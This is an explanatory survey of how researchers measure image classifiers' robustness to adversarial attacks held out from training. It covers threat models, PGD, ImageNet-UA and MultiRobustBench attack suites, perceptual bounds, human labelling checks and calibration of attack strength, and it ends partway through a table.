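# Measuring adversarial robustness against attacks held out from training

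## What a held-out attack test measures

A held-out attack test measures how often a classifier still gives the right answer under an attack that its developers did not use in training or tuning. Researchers also call such attacks "unforeseen" or "unseen". Most published tests concern image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign a picture to one class from a fixed list.

These networks are known to be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make the model err without changing the true label. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) illustrates this with a photograph of a black swan. Every red, green and blue value in the altered copy is within 32 of the original, on a scale from 0 to 255. A person still recognises the swan, but a standard network confidently assigns the picture to another class.

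### Threat models, norms and adversarial training

Any classifier fails if the attacker may replace the picture with a different one, so a measurement needs a limit on the attacker. This limit, called a threat model, specifies which alterations the attacker may make and what the attacker knows about the model. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) makes the usual distinction between white-box attackers, who have the model's gradients, and black-box attackers, who see only its outputs. The gradients show how a small change in each pixel would affect the model's loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse.

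The most common way to limit the alterations is to bound their Lp norm, a measure of the size of the change in pixel values. For example, if three pixel values are 120, 64 and 250 and the L∞ bound is 8, the attacker may move the 120 anywhere between 112 and 128, the 64 between 56 and 72, and the 250 between 242 and 255, where the scale ends. If the attacker picks 128, 56 and 255, the L∞ norm is the largest single change, 8. The L1 norm is the sum of the sizes of the changes, 21, and the L2 norm, the ordinary Euclidean distance, is about 12.4. If the attacker changes only the 120, moving it to 140, the L∞ bound is broken, but the L1 norm is only 20. An L1 bound of 21 would allow both changes, so which pictures are permitted depends on the choice of norm.

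The bound is the distortion size, written ε. Many papers rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so an ε of 8 becomes 8/255, or about 0.03.

Within the permitted set, the attacker looks for the picture with the highest loss. The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write for the L∞ case as

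$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $y$ its true label, $\theta$ the model's parameters, $L$ the loss and $S$ the set of allowed changes. Each step moves every pixel value by $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss, and the projection $\Pi$ returns any value outside the allowed range to its edge. With steps of 2 and a bound of 8, a value that starts at 120 and keeps rising reaches 128 after four steps. A fifth step takes it to 130, and the projection returns it to 128.

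Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. The developer looks for parameters that keep the loss low on the worst permitted version of each picture:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

A model's robust accuracy is the share of inputs it still classifies correctly after an attack. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, adversarial training raised robust accuracy substantially but left it well below accuracy on unaltered pictures. They used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, and an L∞ bound of 8. After ordinary training, their larger network classified 95.2% of unaltered test pictures correctly and 3.5% after a PGD attack. Adversarial training with seven PGD steps lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures to 87.3% and raised robust accuracy under a 20-step attack to 45.8%.

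### When the attacker changes methods

A robust accuracy of 45.8% applies to one kind of attacker, the kind the developers trained against. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) objected that real adversaries adapt. They wrote that online advertisers, for example, perturb the pixels of their ads to defeat ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. A 2023 version of the paper repeats the example and enlarges its benchmark, ImageNet-UA.

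The work they cite for it supports a slightly different account. *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018) does report an arms race, but over page markup. Facebook kept rewriting the code behind its "Sponsored" caption so that ad blockers could not find it. The researchers made the perturbed ads themselves to test what would happen once ad blockers began to classify the visible page. They fooled all seven visual detectors they tried. An ad blocker runs on the user's computer, so an advertiser can download it and prepare a white-box attack at leisure. One detector compared images with a stored copy of a logo that marks ads, using a coarse summary of light and dark areas. Small pixel noise did not affect it, but adding up to three transparent rows and columns to the logo did, without changing how the page looked.

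Developers could respond by retraining on the altered ads they encounter. Tramèr and colleagues expected this to help little, because making a new perturbation takes far less effort than making a new model, and because a retrained model would probably not withstand other kinds of perturbation. Kang and colleagues tested whether training against one kind of perturbation protects a model against others, using a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

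Each model was scored relative to one trained against the attack being tested, with 100 meaning equal performance. Raising the L∞ bound in training from 4 to 16 increased the score against L∞ attacks from 72.1 to 89.1, but lowered the average score against six attacks not used in training from 42.3 to 37.5. A developer who looked only at the L∞ scores would therefore have picked the model that did worse on the other attacks. L∞ training still helped substantially against those attacks, since a model without any adversarial training averaged 14.0.

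### Unforeseen robustness as an expected accuracy

In the 2023 version, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues define the unforeseen robustness of a classifier $f$ as its expected accuracy over inputs and over a distribution of attacks:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D},\; A\sim\mathcal{A}}\Big[\min_{x' \in S^{A}_{x}} \mathbf{1}\{f(x')=y\}\Big]$$

In the formula, $S^{A}_{x}$ is the set of altered versions of picture $x$ that attack $A$ may produce. The bracketed indicator is 1 if the classifier gives the true label for an altered version and 0 otherwise. Its minimum over the set is 1 only when the classifier is right on every permitted version. The formula averages this minimum over pictures drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and attacks drawn from $\mathcal{A}$. If $\mathcal{A}$ contains a single attack, the result is ordinary robust accuracy.

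A model's unforeseen robustness depends heavily on $\mathcal{A}$. Suppose a model keeps 60% accuracy when attackers warp the picture and 20% when they add simulated snow. If attackers use the two methods equally often, its unforeseen robustness is 40%. If they use snow nine times in ten, it is 24%. Nobody knows these frequencies for real attackers, let alone for methods that do not exist yet, so Kaufmann and colleagues substitute eight equally weighted attacks for the unknown distribution. The formula also assumes a fairly mild attacker, who draws an attack without regard to the picture. An attacker who tried every method on each picture and kept whichever worked would do at least as much damage.

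The minimum is also hard to compute in practice. PGD doesn't search the whole permitted set, so it can miss adversarial examples. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure.

Kaufmann and colleagues add two rules for defenders, who must let the attacker compute gradients through the model and may not use any attack in $\mathcal{A}$ when building the defence. The second rule distinguishes this quantity from an average over several familiar attacks.

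### What the defender is allowed to know

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) makes the defender's knowledge part of the definition. It treats each attack as a function that takes an image, its label and a model, and returns the permitted version of the image with the highest loss. The set $K$ contains all attacks that can occur at test time, and the learner's knowledge set, $K_{\text{learner}}$, contains those whose details the learning algorithm may use.

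The evaluation is a game in which the environment fixes $K$, $K_{\text{learner}}$ and a threshold $\gamma$, and the learner then produces a model from the training data and $K_{\text{learner}}$ alone. The learner wins if the model's error against $K$ is at most $\gamma$ times the lowest error that any model of the same class could reach. If that lowest error were 40% and $\gamma$ were 1.25, the learner would win with an error of up to 50%. Because the threshold is relative to the best achievable error, a learner doesn't lose just because the attacks are hard for every model in the class. Dai and colleagues leave open how to combine errors over $K$. One can average them, take the worst, or set a separate threshold for each attack.

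How the two sets overlap gives three settings:

- Full knowledge means that $K_{\text{learner}}$ equals $K$. Work on defending against several Lp norms at once usually falls here, since researchers train and test on the same norms.
- Partial knowledge means that the learner knows some of the test attacks. An attacker might be free to make any change that leaves a person's reading of the picture intact, while the developer can model only the Lp-bounded part of that space.
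- No knowledge means that the sets share nothing, as when a developer prepares for imperceptible noise and the attacker pastes a visible patch onto the picture.

Dai and colleagues class unforeseen attacks as partial knowledge, while the rule of Kaufmann and colleagues bars the defender from using anything from the test distribution, which, read literally, means no knowledge. The two papers disagree less than this suggests because they refer to different sets of attacks. Dai and colleagues mean everything an attacker might do in deployment, including the familiar attacks, whereas Kaufmann and colleagues mean the list of attacks an evaluator runs. When a paper reports robustness with "partial knowledge", a reader needs to find out which of the two sets its $K$ stands for.

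### Four meanings of "unseen"

Authors apply the word to at least four kinds of novelty, and the evidence they yield differs a good deal.

A held-out attack can be **a new algorithm within a known threat model**. The attacker searches the same set of permitted perturbations more effectively. The revised text of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reports an extreme case, in CIFAR-10 networks trained on examples from the fast gradient sign method, which takes one full-size step where PGD takes many small ones. The larger network scored 95.1% under that one-step attack, 90.3% on unaltered images and 0.0% under PGD with the same L∞ bound. It had overfitted to the narrow range of examples that the one-step method produces.

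Differences among current models are smaller. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, a paper from November 2026, lists results for ImageNet classifiers under PGD and under AutoAttack, a standard package of several attack algorithms, both with an L∞ bound of 4/255. Eleven of the classifiers were 2.3 to 6.0 points less accurate under AutoAttack. One model led another by 2.4 points under PGD but trailed it by 0.7 points under AutoAttack, a gap of seven pictures out of the 1,000 tested. Both formal definitions above identify an attack by its permitted set, so a better algorithm for the same set corrects the earlier measurement and does not count as a new attack.

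Some held-out attacks make the same kind of change as the training attacks, but with **a larger distortion size**. Dai and colleagues point out that a model trained for an L2 bound of 0.50 already faces a mismatch when tested at 0.51, and that its accuracy should fall gradually. The fall is not always gradual. Stutz and colleagues tested L∞-trained networks on three datasets. The networks could reject inputs when their confidence was low, so the results below are error rates, in per cent, among the attacked inputs they accepted.

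| Dataset | L∞, size used in training | L∞, larger size | L2 | Altered border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.7 (ε = 0.3) | 100.0 (ε = 0.4) | 81.5 (ε = 3) | 73.7 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 56.0 (ε = 0.03) | 88.4 (ε = 0.06) | 99.4 (ε = 2) | 33.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 62.7 (ε = 0.03) | 93.7 (ε = 0.06) | 98.4 (ε = 2) | 78.7 |

On MNIST, raising the perturbation bound from 0.3 to 0.4 took the model from almost no errors to misclassifying every image. Mądry and colleagues saw a similarly sharp rise in errors in their own MNIST network. They suspected the cause was its first layer, which had learned to cut off pixel values at thresholds tuned to the training bound.

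An attack that uses a new norm still adds pixel changes but has to spread them differently. On an MNIST digit, an L2 budget of 3 spread evenly over 25 pixels changes each by 0.6, twice what the L∞ bound in training allowed. For CIFAR-10, the L2 column tests a larger size as well as a new norm. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, and an L2 budget of 2 spread evenly over all of them changes each by about 0.036, more than the 0.03 allowed in training. The same is true of SVHN, whose pictures have the same dimensions.

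Testing under a new norm can also overstate a model's robustness if the attack searches poorly. Mądry and colleagues first reported that their MNIST network held up well against L2 changes as large as 4.5. They later withdrew that claim because an attack that does not use gradients found many adversarial examples that PGD had missed.

In a test with **a new distortion family**, the attacker alters the image in a different way, such as by warping, recolouring or simulating weather. Pixel distance is often a poor measure of how much these alterations change an image's appearance. For example, shifting a picture of thin black and white stripes sideways by one stripe changes every pixel by the maximum amount, but the picture looks much the same. In the last column of the table, the attacker could make any change to a border two or three pixels wide but could not alter the interior. This raised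 the error sharply on MNIST, but on SVHN the error was 33.6%, lower than the 56.0% under the attack used in training. An attack from a new family is not necessarily hard, and comparing error rates across families is of little use until the attacks have been matched in strength.

### The parts of an evaluation

To measure robustness to new families of attacks, an evaluator chooses a suite of attacks and sets a distortion size for each, so that none is trivial and none destroys the content of the image. Each attack needs enough optimization to come close to the minimum in the definition. The evaluator then combines the accuracies into a summary score, which can be the average, the worst case, or the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every attack. Leaderboards rank models by such scores, but further tests are needed to learn whether the ranking holds when someone adds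 an attack. All of this assumes that developers kept the test attacks out of training and tuning, which is harder to guarantee once the attack code is public.

Interpreting the scores raises further problems. Random blur, noise and weather effects, known as common corruptions, also test a model on changes it did not train on. They take much less computation than attacks, so it matters how closely the two kinds of score agree. Text has no pixel values, so language models need other ways to define a permitted change. Developers mostly want to know how a model will handle attacks that nobody has devised yet, and a score on today's held-out attacks is at best a predictor of that.

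## How suites of held-out image attacks are built

A general test suite needs attacks that work on any photograph, have adjustable strength and can be optimized by gradient search. In 2019 few attacks outside the Lp family met these conditions, so Kang and colleagues wrote four new ones for the first version of ImageNet-UA. The 2023 version by Kaufmann and colleagues has nineteen attacks, all built the same way.

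### The common recipe

Each attack is a function $A$ that takes a picture $x$ and a set of hidden variables $\delta$ and returns a distorted picture:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = A(x, \delta), \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

The norm is L2 for some attacks and L∞ for others. Unlike in an ordinary Lp attack, the bound applies to the hidden variables $\delta$, not the pixels. In simulated snow, for example, $\delta$ sets the brightness of the flakes, so the pixels under a flake can change a lot while the rest of the picture stays the same. The attack's permitted set is every picture that $A$ can produce from $x$ within the bound.

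Because $A$ is differentiable, the attacker can calculate how a small change in each hidden variable would affect the model's loss. PGD then works as it does on pixels, starting from random values of $\delta$. The main attacks in the 2023 ImageNet-UA take 80 to 100 steps per image. The random start has little effect on the average score. When Kaufmann and colleagues repeated the evaluation of two networks with five seeds, the standard deviations of that score were 0.1 and 0.04 percentage points.

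The published formula for the 2023 attacks minimizes the loss on the true label, which would find the image that the model classifies most easily. A reimplementation should maximize that loss instead. The first version of the attacks does minimize a loss, but it is the loss for a randomly chosen wrong class, so the attack is meant to cause one particular mistake. This is harder than causing any mistake at all, which is one reason not to compare accuracies across the two versions.

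### Elastic, JPEG, Snow and Gabor

Four attacks appear in the scores of both versions. One of them, Elastic, warps the image. Kang and colleagues describe its hidden variables as a grid $W$ with one vector per pixel, whose horizontal and vertical components may each be at most $\varepsilon$ pixels long. A Gaussian filter smooths $W$ into a grid $V$ by averaging each vector with its neighbours. The attack then gives each pixel $(i,j)$ of the new image the value found at $(i,j)+V(i,j)$ in the original.

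That point usually falls between pixels, so the attack interpolates. Suppose the arrow points 0.3 of a pixel to the right, and in the original image the pixel at its position has value 100 and the right-hand neighbour has value 200. The new value is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 200 = 130. Interpolation also makes the gradient search possible, because the value changes continuously as the arrow grows. The filter has a standard deviation of about 3 pixels and prevents the attack from scattering pixels one by one. A single 8-pixel arrow surrounded by arrows of length zero shrinks to about 0.14 of a pixel, while an arrow in the middle of a large region of equal arrows keeps its length.

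The JPEG attack adds noise to the compressed form of the picture. JPEG compression converts the colours, cuts the picture into small blocks and describes each block as a mixture of wave patterns, from a flat tone to fine stripes. Each pattern has a coefficient, and the attacker may change every coefficient by up to $\varepsilon$. Changing one coefficient adds a faint pattern to the whole block. The attack then rounds the coefficients, as compression does, and turns them back into pixels. Ordinary rounding gives PGD no useful gradient, because a small change in a coefficient usually doesn't change the rounded value. Kang and colleagues therefore adapted a differentiable substitute from earlier work.

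Apart from the rounding, all these conversions are linear, so the JPEG attack is similar to ordinary pixel noise. The results of Kaufmann and colleagues fit this. After adversarial training on L2 noise, a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, kept 39.7% accuracy under JPEG and at most 19.4% under each of the other seven attacks in the score. Without adversarial training, the same kind of network scored 0.0% under JPEG. So when a developer trains on L2 noise, the JPEG attack is held out but still similar to the training attack.

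The Snow attack starts with a grid that is zero except at a few random positions. A filter spreads each non-zero entry into a flake, and the attack lays the flakes over the picture. The search adjusts the brightness of each flake, so it can brighten the flakes that mislead the model and dim the others. In the first version, it also adjusts the direction of the flakes. In Kang and colleagues' example pictures, the snow is lighter after the search than before it but does more damage.

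The Gabor attack covers the picture with a striped texture. A Gabor kernel is a small patch of parallel stripes that fades towards its edges. The attack places kernels at the non-zero entries of a sparse random grid and adds them together. Kang and colleagues describe searching over the kernels' properties, such as stripe orientation, while Kaufmann and colleagues describe searching over the grid's entries, which determine how strongly each kernel shows. The two versions may therefore allow different pictures.

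### The four newer core attacks

The 2023 score adds four attacks:

- Wood overlays a pattern of concentric rings, calculated as the sine of the distance from a point. The hidden variables alter the inputs to the sine, which distorts the rings.
- Glitch simulates a corrupted image. It greys out the picture, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colour channels separately within each bar.
- Kaleidoscope lays randomly coloured polygons over the picture. The search changes the fill colour of each polygon and the brightness of the pixels along its border.
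- Pixel divides the picture into square blocks and makes each one look coarser by moving it towards its average colour. The search decides how far to go in each block.

Some of these functions damage a picture heavily before any search takes place. Kaufmann and colleagues measured this on 1,000 pictures, using a standard ResNet-50 that classified 75.2% of the unaltered pictures correctly. Snow with random hidden variables left accuracy at 74.8%, and the search then lowered it to 3.1%. Kaleidoscope with random hidden variables lowered accuracy to 6.3%, and the search lowered it only to 4.3%. Kaleidoscope therefore mostly tests this network's ability to recognise an object behind coloured shapes, and the adversary's choices add little. A small vision transformer, which has a different architecture, kept 47.7% accuracy under random Kaleidoscope and 4.7% after the search. Whether an attack is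 close to a random corruption or a real adversarial test can therefore depend on the model.

### From six test attacks to nineteen

The first version of ImageNet-UA scores a model on six attacks, which are L1, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor. It leaves L2 and L∞ out of the average because developers commonly train on them. JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor were new. Fog covers the picture with haze from the diamond-square algorithm, a computer graphics method that builds an irregular surface by repeatedly subdividing a grid, and the attack optimizes the algorithm's parameters. Elastic is a modified version of an existing attack, and L1 uses a better search method than before. Projection onto the allowed set is difficult for an L1 bound, so Kang and colleagues replaced PGD with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which averages the current picture with other permitted pictures and so never leaves the set.

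The two versions share a title and an online archive entry, so a reader who follows a citation to ImageNet-UA may find either one. The October 2023 version describes eighteen of its nineteen attacks, all but Elastic, as novel. Four of those eighteen were new in 2019, so fourteen are new since the first version.

Eight of the nineteen attacks are core attacks, which are used to calculate the benchmark score. Kaufmann and colleagues chose them for their diversity and effectiveness on models of different sizes. The suite no longer includes L1, and Fog is now one of the eleven extra attacks, which are meant for tuning defences and more thorough testing. The extras include motion-like blur, whirlpools, coloured dots and shifts in hue. Klotski cuts the picture into blocks and slides them around. Texture whitens the inside of objects while keeping their outlines. Mix blends in parts of a picture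 from a different class, which makes it the attack most likely to change the true label.

The 2023 version also uses all 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of 100, and it averages plain robust accuracy instead of relative scores. Scores from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable.

### Warping with StAdv

Elastic derives from StAdv, which Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, introduced. StAdv also moves pixels along a field of arrows $f$ and interpolates between them, but it has no hard limit. It looks for the field that minimizes

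$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(x, f) + \tau\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}}(f)$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ falls as the model comes closer to predicting the attacker's chosen wrong class. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}}$ adds up the differences between neighbouring arrows, and $\tau$ sets the weight of this sum. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}}$ is zero when the whole picture shifts sideways, because all the arrows are equal, and large when one region is torn away from the next. The attack succeeded in 99.56% and 98.84% of attempts against two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks.

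A penalty of this kind helps an attacker keep changes to a picture inconspicuous, but it makes it harder for an evaluator to test every model against an attack of the same strength. For MultiRobustBench, Dai and colleagues therefore ran StAdv at 20 sizes $\varepsilon$ up to 0.1, and lowered the penalty as the size grew by setting $\tau = 0.0025/\varepsilon$.

*Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that attacks like StAdv tend to rearrange pixels within particular regions, whatever the value of $\tau$, and seldom transform the picture as a whole, so rotating, stretching or tilting the entire picture needs separate attacks. Dai and colleagues built such attacks too, but left them out of the ranking because they found them much weaker than StAdv.

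### Recolouring with ReColorAdv

*Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) introduced ReColorAdv, which changes colours by a single rule for the whole picture. If the rule lightens one shade of red, it does so for every pixel of that shade. Laidlaw and Feizi reasoned that people notice a uniform change less than scattered changes of the same size, because it preserves shading and the boundaries of objects, so the attacker can be allowed larger changes.

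ReColorAdv defines the rule with a grid of points in three-dimensional colour space. The search adjusts the new colour assigned to each grid point, and the attack interpolates between the eight nearest grid points for all other colours. The attack limits how far each colour may move along each dimension and penalises moving similar colours in different directions. Laidlaw and Feizi preferred the CIELUV colour space, in which distances roughly match the differences that people see. The same attack in ordinary red, green and blue values left conspicuous bright green spots in one of their examples. ReColorAdv lowered the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to 3.0%.

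Other recolouring attacks are harder to include in a suite. *ColorFool* (2019) presents one that keeps the picture's lightness fixed and recolours objects within ranges that look natural for their type, so that people, for instance, have believable colours. Because these ranges depend on a judgement about what looks natural, an evaluator cannot adjust them as easily as a single number.

### Bounding the attack by perceived difference

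So far each family has had its own unit of size, such as the length of an arrow or the brightness of a flake. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi replaced these units with an estimate of how different two pictures look. Their estimate, LPIPS, compares the reactions of a neural network to the two pictures. The network processes both, and LPIPS takes the outputs of its internal layers, rescales them and joins them into one long vector $\phi(x)$ per picture. The distance is then

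$$d(x, x') = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2$$

The attacker may change the pixels in any way that keeps this distance below $\varepsilon$, so a single picture can combine slight noise, warping and recolouring.

The search is harder than under an Lp bound, because there is no simple formula for the best step or for the projection. Laidlaw and colleagues developed two methods. Perceptual PGD approximates $\phi$ by a linear function near the current picture, works out which small step of a given LPIPS length raises the loss most, and brings the picture back if it has moved too far. The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack instead lets the picture cross the bound at a cost, and maximizes

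$$\mathcal{L}(f(x'), y) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; d(x, x') - \varepsilon\big)$$

The Lagrangian attack starts with a small penalty weight, $\lambda = 0.01$, and runs five rounds, multiplying $\lambda$ by ten whenever a round ends outside the bound. If the final image is still outside, the attack projects it back within the bound. On the 100-class ImageNet subset, one of the paper's most robust models had 29.2% accuracy under Perceptual PGD and 2.4% under the Lagrangian attack. MultiRobustBench runs both attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under both.

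The permitted set now depends on the network that calculates the distance. If each model measured its own distances, each would be tested under a different bound, so Laidlaw and colleagues used AlexNet, an early image classifier, for all their evaluations. They also checked AlexNet's distances against human perception by showing participants two pictures for one second each and asking whether they were the same. Across about 14,000 judgements covering seven kinds of attack, the average AlexNet distance for an attack had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed a difference. This supports using LPIPS as a common unit for those attacks, but it is weaker evidence for snow or coloured polygons, which were not among the seven.

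LPIPS attacks are also not held out for models trained with the method Laidlaw and colleagues proposed, which uses a faster form of the Lagrangian LPIPS attack during training.

### What each suite contains

The attacks that count towards the main score differ considerably between suites:

| Family | ImageNet-UA, first version | ImageNet-UA, 2023 core | MultiRobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | L1 | none | L1, L2, L∞ |
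| Noise in JPEG coefficients | JPEG | JPEG | two JPEG attacks |
| Warping | Elastic | Elastic | Elastic, StAdv |
| Overlays and weather | Fog, Snow, Gabor | Snow, Gabor, Wood, Kaleidoscope | none |
| Image faults | none | Glitch, Pixel | none |
| Recolouring | none | none | ReColorAdv |
| Perceptual bound | none | none | LPIPS |

The second JPEG attack in MultiRobustBench limits the L1 norm of the change in coefficients. Kang and colleagues had released this attack with the code for the first ImageNet-UA. Of the ImageNet-UA attacks, Dai and colleagues considered only Elastic and JPEG suited to CIFAR-10, so they left Snow, Fog and Gabor out of the ranking.

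Five of the nine attack types in MultiRobustBench add noise to pixels or JPEG coefficients, compared with one of the eight core attacks in ImageNet-UA. Half of ImageNet-UA's core attacks lay something over the picture, while none of the attacks in MultiRobustBench do. Training against pixel noise is therefore likely to raise a model's average score more on MultiRobustBench, and being able to recognise partly covered objects should help more on ImageNet-UA.

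### Attacks that combine families

These suites apply most of their attacks one at a time, but an attacker could recolour a picture and then add noise. Laidlaw and Feizi proved that such a combination can produce pictures that neither attack can produce alone. For example, a grey picture might have two pixels, with values 200 and 100. The noise attack may change each pixel by up to 8, and the brightness attack may brighten or darken the whole picture by up to 10%. Brightening by 10% gives 220 and 110, and adding 8 to the first pixel and subtracting 8 from the second gives 228 and 102. The noise attack alone could not produce this picture, because the first pixel has changed by 28. The brightness attack alone could not produce it either, because it changes both pixels by the same proportion.

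In practice, one combination of ReColorAdv with other attacks lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network to 3.6%. An average over individual attacks does not reflect this weakness unless the suite includes the combination as a separate attack.

CARBEN, a benchmark that Hsiung and colleagues published in 2022, tests combinations of attacks. According to Dai and colleagues, it applies L∞ noise together with changes in hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation, and searches for the most damaging order. Dai and colleagues object that the colour changes and rotations apply to the whole picture and are much weaker than ReColorAdv and StAdv, so they doubt that CARBEN measures robustness to multiple attacks well. This is a fair criticism of the attacks in CARBEN, but it doesn't count against testing combinations, because a suite could combine the stronger attacks instead.

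### Whether people still recognise the pictures

If pixel noise is kept within a small bound, it is safe to assume that a picture's true label stays the same. That assumption is less safe for snow, polygons and glitches, which are plainly visible, so Kaufmann and colleagues asked people to label the attacked pictures. Four people rated each picture, either choosing a class from a list or marking the picture as too corrupted to judge, and the majority decided. The last column below contains the pictures in neither published category, presumably because the raters chose a wrong class.

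| Pictures | Correct label, % | Corrupted or ambiguous, % | Remainder, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.4 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| Gabor | 93.4 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| JPEG | 93.4 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| Kaleidoscope | 93.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Pixel | 92.6 | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| Elastic | 92.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Wood | 91.4 | 1.8 | 6.8 |
| Snow | 90.0 | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| Glitch | 80.2 | 16.0 | 3.8 |

The published average for human accuracy on attacked pictures is 91.2%, although the eight rows average 90.8%. Both are far above the 27.7% that the best model in the paper's main results averaged on the same eight attacks. Pictures that people can no longer recognise after an attack can explain only a small part of that gap, though they matter more for Glitch. If people fail to recognise one Glitch picture in five, the realistic maximum for a model on that attack is nearer 80% than 100%, and the maximum for the average across attacks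 is about 91%. No current result in the benchmark is close enough to that maximum for it to affect the ranking much.

The kind of mistake people made also changed, which the averages don't show. People marked attacked pictures as corrupted about as often as unaltered ones, 4.5% against 4.2%. But the responses counted neither as correct nor as corrupted grew from 0.4% to 4.8% on average. If those are wrong answers, people misread a small share of the attacked pictures while believing they could still judge them. The instructions probably contributed, since they told raters that one of the labels was present and asked them to choose "corrupted" only when necessary.

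The result applies to the eight core attacks at the medium distortion size, one of three in the benchmark. It does not establish that labels survive at the high setting or under extra attacks such as Mix. The task was also easier than the benchmark because it had fewer classes. The paper gives the number as 200 in one place and 100 in another, while a model must distinguish 1,000. The search fits each picture to the model under attack, so a more robust model might lead to pictures that confuse people more, and the rates could differ between models.

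Participants in the perception study by Laidlaw and colleagues judged whether two pictures differed at all. They did not name the object, so the study did not directly test whether a change preserves the label. An invisible change almost certainly preserves it, but a visible change may too. A suite that accepted only invisible changes would have to drop most snow and fog attacks.

### What the suites leave out

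The recipe favours attacks that have a gradient and a bound and that work on any picture, but many real attacks don't fit this description. The best known are adversarial patches, in which the attacker controls every pixel in a small area, as with a printed sticker. Laidlaw and colleagues place patches outside their perceptual bound, since a patch can be obvious without changing what the picture shows. Dai and colleagues include no patches in their ranking. The closest equivalent in ImageNet-UA is Prison, which lays grey bars across the picture and optimizes only the pixels inside them, but it is one of the eleven extras and does not count towards the main score.

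Kang and colleagues also left out attacks that use physical objects, such as altered stop signs or patterned spectacle frames that mislead face recognition. Someone has to make the object, and each attack works only for one type of picture, so there is good reason to keep such attacks out of a general image benchmark. But a good score on the benchmark may not extend to road signs or faces.

Kang and colleagues considered early attacks made with generative models too weak, too unstable or limited to simple pictures. Image generators have improved since then, so this objection is much weaker now. Kaufmann and colleagues also objected that a generator's output is often hard to bound. A generator can change the pose, the background and the lighting at once, and no obvious number $\varepsilon$ limits all three. Without a limit, an evaluator cannot tell whether a model failed because the attack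 was strong or because the picture no longer shows the same thing.

Some very simple changes also fall outside the recipe. For example, Tramèr and colleagues defeated an ad blocker's logo detector by adding transparent rows and columns to the image. The number of added rows is a whole number, so PGD has no gradient to use, and the attacker can find a value that works by trying a few.

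## Setting attack strength across different distortions

Each family of attacks has its own unit for ε, so an evaluator can't tell from ε alone whether an Elastic attack with ε = 4 is stronger than L∞ noise with ε = 8. To compare or average accuracies across attacks, the evaluator therefore needs a way to choose ε for each one. Published suites have based the choice on how hard an attack is for a model trained against it, how visible the attack is to people, or the evaluator's judgement.

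### How a single small size misleads

Kang and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-50 against L2 noise and plotted its accuracy under L2 and Elastic attacks of increasing size. At small sizes, the network seemed to defend well against Elastic attacks. Someone who tested only those sizes could have reported that training on pixel noise also protects against warping, but tests at larger sizes showed that it did not.

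Models can differ little in accuracy until an attack is strong enough to cause errors. In the smallest Elastic attack in the suite, displacements are limited to a quarter of a pixel before smoothing, so the picture hardly changes and almost any reasonably robust model does well. A network trained against Elastic classified 85.9% of pictures correctly at that size and 22.5% at the largest size.

Testing over a narrow range of attack sizes can also mislead. When Kang and colleagues tested L∞-trained networks against L2 noise, L∞ training appeared to help over one range and hurt over another. They write that adversarial training against one distortion often improves accuracy under small attacks of another kind but lowers it under large ones. The range therefore has to be wide and cover a similar span of difficulty for each attack.

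### Difficulty for a trained model

Kang and colleagues measure an attack's difficulty by Adversarial Training Accuracy (ATA). For an attack $A$ of size ε, ATA is the best robust accuracy that a fixed network architecture reaches when trained against $A$. They used a ResNet-50 for the 100-class ImageNet subset and a ResNet-56 for CIFAR-10. A low ATA means that the attack is hard even for a model trained against it.

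The range of attack sizes starts at $\varepsilon_{\min}$, which is so small that a network trained against the attack is about as accurate under it as an ordinary network is on unaltered pictures. The size then doubles repeatedly up to $\varepsilon_{\max}$. On the ImageNet subset, $\varepsilon_{\max}$ is the size at which the trained network's accuracy falls below 25% or people can no longer recognise the pictures. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy threshold is 40% because there are fewer classes.

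Doubling ε does not raise the difficulty of every attack equally. If most of the sizes for one attack were easy, that attack would look artificially weak. Kang and colleagues therefore use L∞ at six sizes, each double the last, as the reference. For every other attack, they choose the six sizes whose ATA values have the smallest total absolute difference from the six L∞ values. This meant leaving out ε = 1 for Elastic and skipping from 25 to 400 for Gabor. The table gives the ATA in per cent at each chosen size, with the size in brackets.

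| Size | L∞ | Gabor | Elastic | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 84.6 (ε = 1) | 84.0 (ε = 6.25) | 85.9 (ε = 0.25) | 85.8 (ε = 128) |
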